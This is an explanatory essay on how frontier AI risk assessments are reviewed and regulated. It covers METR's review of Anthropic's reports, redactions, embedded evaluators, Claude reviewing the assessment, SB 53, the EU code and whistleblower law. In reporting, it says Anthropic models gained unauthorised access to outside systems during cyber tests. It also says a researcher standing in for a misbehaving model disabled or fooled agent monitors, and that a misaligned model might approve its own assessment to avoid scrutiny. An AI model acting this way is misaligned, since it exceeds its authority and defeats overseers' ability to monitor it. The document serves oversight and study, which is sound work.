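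In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) paraphrased the statement the same way on the day of publication. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as about two.

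The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, and the suspicion that the estimate was too high gave some support to "not yet". The statement still looks like a mild case of shading by omission, though nobody has shown that anyone intended it. If the assessors thought there was a 40% chance that they had passed a factor of two, "not yet by a factor of 2" would describe their best guess accurately, but it would do so equally well if they thought the chance was 5%. Readers couldn't tell the difference, and the figure was close to the line that can trigger a compulsory external review. "Probably not yet, but we may have" would have been no longer and would have revealed no secrets.

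METR then made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
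| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |

That much uncertainty makes it impossible to tell whether the true figure was above or below two. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, Anthropic's staff had said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Faster work doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because researchers still have to wait for training runs and many experiments fail.

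In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), writing in a personal capacity that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. This is somewhat uncertain because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

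Cotra also quotes Anthropic's filing for its share sale, which warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. The filing came after the August report, so the company's view may have changed. But a company preparing to sell shares also has different incentives, because investors can sue if it leaves out an important risk.

Anthropic had changed the definition of the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the August report applied to. Under the new wording, AI must make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, and overall progress must also speed up. The company explained the change in the policy's public changelog. The reasoning makes sense because the threshold is meant to detect an accelerating trend, but the timing is awkward. Anthropic could have reported its result under both definitions, as careful banks do when they change a risk model. The change may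 not have mattered much, because METR found that overall progress had roughly doubled too.

### How independent is METR?

METR has the kind of financial independence that Gujarat's auditors lacked before the reform. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for assessing research speed. Anthropic did give METR free tokens to use its models, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

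But METR still depends on Anthropic for internal data that nobody else can provide, and Anthropic may not invite back a reviewer that embarrasses it too badly. So far, criticising Anthropic doesn't seem to have harmed METR. It said publicly in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and by the autumn it had much better access. It did, though, accept Anthropic's overall conclusion about the level of risk in May, October and November, while criticising the case for it. The risk may really have been low each time, but a reviewer that wanted to keep its access might have written much the same. The hardest test of the relationship will come if METR rejects a conclusion that matters commercially.

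Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the May and October reviews. It did neither, and the October reviewers reported only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. But a veto, like OpenAI's threat to its former employees' equity, can influence what people write even if the company never uses it. Anthropic reduced that danger in the spring by letting METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had blocked it.

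Redaction had a much larger effect in November. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

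Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since evidence about how AI speeds up research may well reveal how to speed it up, and helping rivals do so could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and Sam McCandlish, the co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer who approves its Risk Reports, presumably has a large stake in the company. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

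Less redaction than this is possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk of AI agents acting against their developers at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing METR had seen that was important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since data on research speed are worth more to competitors. For the most sensitive material, a second organisation could read the same evidence and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion as METR. Rivals would learn nothing new, and readers would no longer depend on METR alone.

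### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access to its internal tools and systems. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six have access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, as well as company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The October review of the misalignment argument took place under the older, more restrictive terms.

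An outsider who receives only a report can check its reasoning but can't easily tell what the company left out. METR discovered the missing survey answer because Anthropic told it more than the public report contained. An embedded evaluator could look up the original answers.

A METR researcher had already spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents (METR, 2026). Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that the same attack would be very hard for current models. A reviewer who had only read a description of the monitoring could not have established either point.

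Preparing material for a reviewer can itself expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set the search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

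The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's staff had not yet found it a month later, so the company's assessors didn't know about it when they rated the risk of sabotage by that model as very low but not negligible. Knowing about it might not have changed their rating, because the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

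Embedded access also has limits. In the assessment of research speed, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR hadn't asked to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa, and the access it got exceeded its expectations. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Embedded evaluators should keep a public count of the requests the company declines, even if they can't describe them.

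Evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff may also come to share their views. Anthropic's ban on close personal relationships covers family, partners and housemates, but not friendships formed at work or the hope of a job there. METR could reduce this risk by rotating its evaluators and having someone who has never worked at Anthropic edit the final report. It could also require evaluators to wait a year before taking a job at a company they have reviewed.

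### Claude as a reviewer

The August report includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". An AI reviewer avoids some of the problems of human reviewers. It owns no shares and has no career at the company to protect. It can read 186 pages in minutes, and it can see the unredacted text without secrets reaching a competitor.

But Anthropic controls Claude's review, because it trains Claude, writes its instructions and decides which answer to publish. If a model reported a serious flaw in 60% of its attempts at reviewing a document, a company that ran it up to five times would have a 92% chance of getting a clean review it could publish. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic did this, but readers need to know the instructions and the number of attempts before they can give much weight to a favourable review.

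Another difficulty is that this part of the report is about whether Anthropic's models are misaligned. A model might approve the assessment because it is sound or, if the model is misaligned, to avoid scrutiny. Anthropic anticipates part of this problem in its policy. It warns that more advanced AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and also be able to manipulate the evidence, and it calls for very high standards of evidence at that point.

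Criticism from an AI model is easier to use than its approval because a person can check it. If Claude points out that a survey summary counts a missing answer as a "no", a person can check the original answers, whatever produced the objection. Anthropic could measure how well this works by planting ten such errors in a draft and counting how many the model finds. It should also give the draft to other developers' models, which are less likely to share Claude's blind spots, though it would have to run them on its own secure systems or remove the most sensitive details first. The reviewing model would also need the raw data, because the public summary of the February survey did not show that an answer was missing.

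## California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice: legal duties and protection for dissent

Anthropic wrote the rules for its Risk Reports and can change them, as it did in July 2026. Developers now also face some external rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects some of the employees who report them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals more directly with how a company organises and motivates its assessors, but signing it is voluntary.

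### What SB 53 does about shading

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

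The state can fine the company but not the assessor, so the ban doesn't change the assessor's expected penalty for shading, which was 6 units in the earlier payoff example. It probably affects managers more. An executive who asks for softer wording may now be asking the company to break the law, and an assessor can refuse on those grounds without seeming difficult.

However, the fine is small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company that could be fined. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Only the attorney general can seek the fine, and only from the larger developers.

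Other duties make particular kinds of shading harder.

| Way to shade a report | What SB 53 requires | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a reassuring word or leave out a scenario | No misleading statements, and a published summary of each new model's risk assessment | A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances |
| Run a weak test | Disclosure of how far outside evaluators took part | Any length of testing, since the act sets no minimum |
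| Loosen the safety framework | Publication of a material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Looser warning lines in a single test plan |
| Redact awkward evidence | A description of what the company removed and why, and five years' storage of the full text | Redactions for trade secrets or security |

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. Legislators had planned to make the assessments public but settled for confidential summaries. Companies may be more candid in these, since customers and rivals won't read them. The summaries also give the state a dated record of what the company said it believed, which would be useful after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. But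 the state may be unable to do much about an alarming summary. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

### Whom SB 53 protects

Any employee who reports a breach of SB 53 to the authorities is protected from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe the breach occurred. A smaller group, called "covered employees", is also protected when reporting a danger that doesn't involve a breach of any rule. These employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include catastrophic harm and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Risk assessors clearly qualify, but an engineer who happens to notice something alarming may not, and LawAI expects that courts may have to decide who is covered.

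Late amendments to SB 53 removed protection for contractors, whom AI companies often use for red-teaming and safety tests. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) counts this among the changes that weakened the law. The act doesn't protect outside evaluators either.

A covered employee can report a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must update the person who made the report every month, and at least once a quarter it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. An objection like the Challenger engineers' would therefore reach the directors, but it could arrive too late. With about 110 days between major models, the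 company could release a model after an assessor reports a concern about it but before the next quarterly update.

Anonymity may offer little protection in a small team. If only three people at a company can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, a detailed report about pathogens has three possible writers, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from working out who wrote it. LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under the act if the company identified and punished them.

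Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees when the reason for a dismissal is disputed, as in a case described in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 might not have helped her, though, because child safety falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk and she would have needed to report a breach of the law.

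California's labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is too little to matter to a large developer. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, since the employee can seek damages, legal fees and an order that stops the retaliation while the case continues.

### What the EU code asks of signatories

Companies can sign the code to comply with the EU's AI Act, or comply by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Act allows fines on these developers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a breach could cost a large company far more than in California.

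The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the code's text, divides responsibility for severe risks among four roles and describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume adequate.

| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run research or products |
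| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance that the process works | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit unit |

This would take risk assessment away from the people building the model, which is more than most companies promise in their own frameworks. But the executive in charge of assessment can still report to the chief executive, and the code has no rule about who may dismiss that person, so it would not have made Paul Moore's job at HBOS any safer.

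Signatories of the code promise a "healthy risk culture" in which the people responsible for risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach". One sign of such a culture is that the company sets incentives, and gives assessors enough independence, to "encourage an unbiased assessment". This wording discourages overstating risks as well as understating them. Other signs include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information about severe risks that the person reasonably believes to be true.

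These are only examples, and a company doesn't have to meet every one. The code also doesn't mention shares or launch bonuses, so a company could pay its assessors largely in shares and still argue that it satisfied the code. The Financial Stability Forum's 2009 principle for banks was much more specific and required pay to be independent of the business under review.

The code's provisions on testing are more concrete. It says testers should have enough computing power, staff and access, and it suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. OpenAI's testers had about a week with GPT-4o. In the earlier example of a short test, finding nothing in 20 days would lower the estimated chance of a serious danger to about 0.1%, compared with 3.5% after five days.

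Companies must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched and found no one qualified. The company picks the evaluator, as Gujarat's factories once picked their auditors, but must explain its choice to the EU's AI Office. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office receives the company's own report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

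Few companies had committed to much of this voluntarily. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The median score for governance, the category that includes risk culture, was 20%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each point would have scored 75%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with good practices but few written commitments would score badly.

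SB 53 may discourage companies from improving their safety frameworks. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one.

### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team on 17 November.

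New York already had a broader whistleblower law than California's. It covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken and the danger doesn't threaten 50 casualties. An assessor who works in San Francisco under a California contract can't normally rely on it.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply a similar standard nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither by late August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were urging it to act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three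 years. The draft could weaken the state rules, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Anthropic's reporting channel

In December 2025, Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, reviewed it in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Their reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves the Risk Reports with the chief executive. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president instead.

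The president, Daniela Amodei, co-founded the company and is the chief executive's sister. An assessor who thinks the two approvers softened a report therefore has to complain to one of them or to a close relative of the other. A non-executive director or a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a better recipient for such complaints.

The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it hadn't published, and AIWI found the relationship between them confusing. AIWI also couldn't tell how far the policy covered research partners and non-employees, or on what legal basis Anthropic described reports as protected from retaliation. Still, AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator, and the first to promise continuing reviews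 of how well its channel works. AIWI wants Anthropic to publish the results, such as the number of reports and how often people suffered retaliation. Of the six major companies AIWI tracked, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy in full or nearly in full.

### When nobody has broken a rule

Suppose an assessor at a large Californian developer rates the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon as "moderate". The executives read the draft and follow the company's framework, but they sincerely disagree and publish a rating of "low". The assessor thinks they are badly wrong and wants to tell someone.

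| What the assessor might rely on | Would it protect them? |
|---|---|
| SB 53's ban on misleading statements | Probably not, because the executives acted in good faith and the assessor has little reason to think their view was unreasonable |
| SB 53's protection for reporting a danger | Perhaps, if the assessor has reasonable cause to believe in a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophic harm |
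| SB 53's anonymous channel | The assessor can use it if they sincerely believe in such a danger, but may have no claim if the company identifies and punishes them |
| Anthropic's policy, if they work there | No, because nobody breached the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| SB 53, if they tell a journalist or an outside evaluator | No, because the act doesn't protect reports to either |
| The EU code, if the company signed it | On paper, if they go to the authorities, but the code gives an employee no right to sue |
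| The proposed federal act | More likely than under SB 53, because it has no threshold of 50 casualties |

The second row matters most, and the assessor can't know the answer in advance. SB 53 sets no minimum probability, so a court would have to decide whether a "moderate" chance of a terrible event is a substantial danger. The casualty threshold adds to the doubt, because someone who expects an attack to injure about 40 people, but thinks 200 is possible, has to guess which figure a judge would use.

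The result could be different if an executive had written in an e-mail, "I agree it's moderate, but we need 'low' before the share sale." The published rating would then probably be a misleading statement, and any employee who reported it to the attorney general would be protected. The law therefore protects people who expose dishonesty much better than people who disagree. This suits risk assessment poorly, because sincere people often disagree about risk, and an assessor who wants protection is pushed towards accusing colleagues of lying.

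Vague ratings make this worse. It is hard to show that "low" is false if the company has never defined it. If "low" meant less than a 1% chance a year and most of the company's assessors had estimated 4%, the executives would have a harder time calling their statement reasonable.

A company can fill much of the gap itself. It could promise in assessors' contracts not to punish them for sincerely disagreeing about a rating, whether or not the danger meets any legal test. It could also publish how the assessors' ratings were split, for example "five assessors chose low and two chose moderate", which would reveal no dangerous details.

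### Do protection and rewards bring out information?

The best evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the US Securities and Exchange Commission did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly as a result.

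Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and this covers much of healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of the others. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, since healthcare fraud may also be easier for staff to see. The researchers found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

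In 2010 Congress created an SEC programme that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties when these exceed $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already exposed under state laws. Accounting fraud became less likely among the newly exposed companies, which suggests that the prospect of a paid informant deters some wrongdoing.

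There is less evidence on protection without a reward. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workers filed more workplace safety complaints when their state raised unemployment benefits. Losing a job costs less when benefits are higher, so the finding supports the idea that fear of retaliation keeps people quiet. It also suggests that a year's guaranteed salary might encourage assessors to speak up more than a right to sue would.

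AIWI cites two figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme that should worry anyone designing an internal reporting channel. About 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, but internal reporters accounted for 95% of documented retaliation cases. Reporting internally probably does raise the risk of retaliation, since a company can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, but the two figures describe different groups, so they don't show by how much.

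SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and copying the SEC's rules would add little. The SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, which is the most SB 53 allows for a single violation. Without that threshold, the SEC's maximum share of 30% would still come to only $300,000, while Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. A reward that depends on a penalty also can't cover warnings about dangers that break no rule.

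### The risk of writing it down

Legal duties can also discourage honest reports. If a company publishes a risk rating of "low" and a disaster follows, a memo in which an assessor argued for "moderate" becomes evidence against the company. Its lawyers may therefore advise staff to raise concerns only in conversation. Unwritten concerns are easy to forget or soften, and an assessor can't later prove having raised them.

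Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company estimates a 1% chance of a disaster that would lead to $5 billion in claims. If no memo exists, it has a 20% chance of losing in court.

| What the files contain | Chance of losing in court | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| No memo | 20% | $10 million |
| A memo that nobody answered | 50% | $25 million |
| A memo with a reasoned written answer | 25% | $12.5 million |

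The unanswered memo costs the company $15 million, far more than SB 53's maximum fine, so the pressure not to write things down comes mostly from ordinary lawsuits. But most of that cost disappears if managers answer the memo properly. If the exchange also leads to precautions that cut the chance of disaster by a fifth, to 0.8%, the expected liability returns to $10 million.

SB 53's good-faith exception supports the same approach, because a record that executives considered the objection and gave reasons helps show that their statement was reasonable. The act also exempts whistleblower reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. That keeps the state's copies from the public but wouldn't necessarily stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copies. The EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it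 gives no immunity.

Aviation offers stronger protection. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports promptly. Lawmakers could similarly limit the use of an assessor's dissent in lawsuits, as long as the company answered it in writing before releasing the model. The limit shouldn't cover a dissent that managers ignored, because victims would then lose important evidence in the cases where the company behaved worst.

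A company can also require assessors to put their estimates in writing. If its framework required every assessor to sign a probability estimate before each release, a missing estimate would breach the framework, and the state could fine the company under SB 53. The company's lawyers would then have a reason to insist on the document. Few companies are likely to adopt this rule unless a legislature requires it, because SB 53 penalises a company only for breaking commitments it chose to make.
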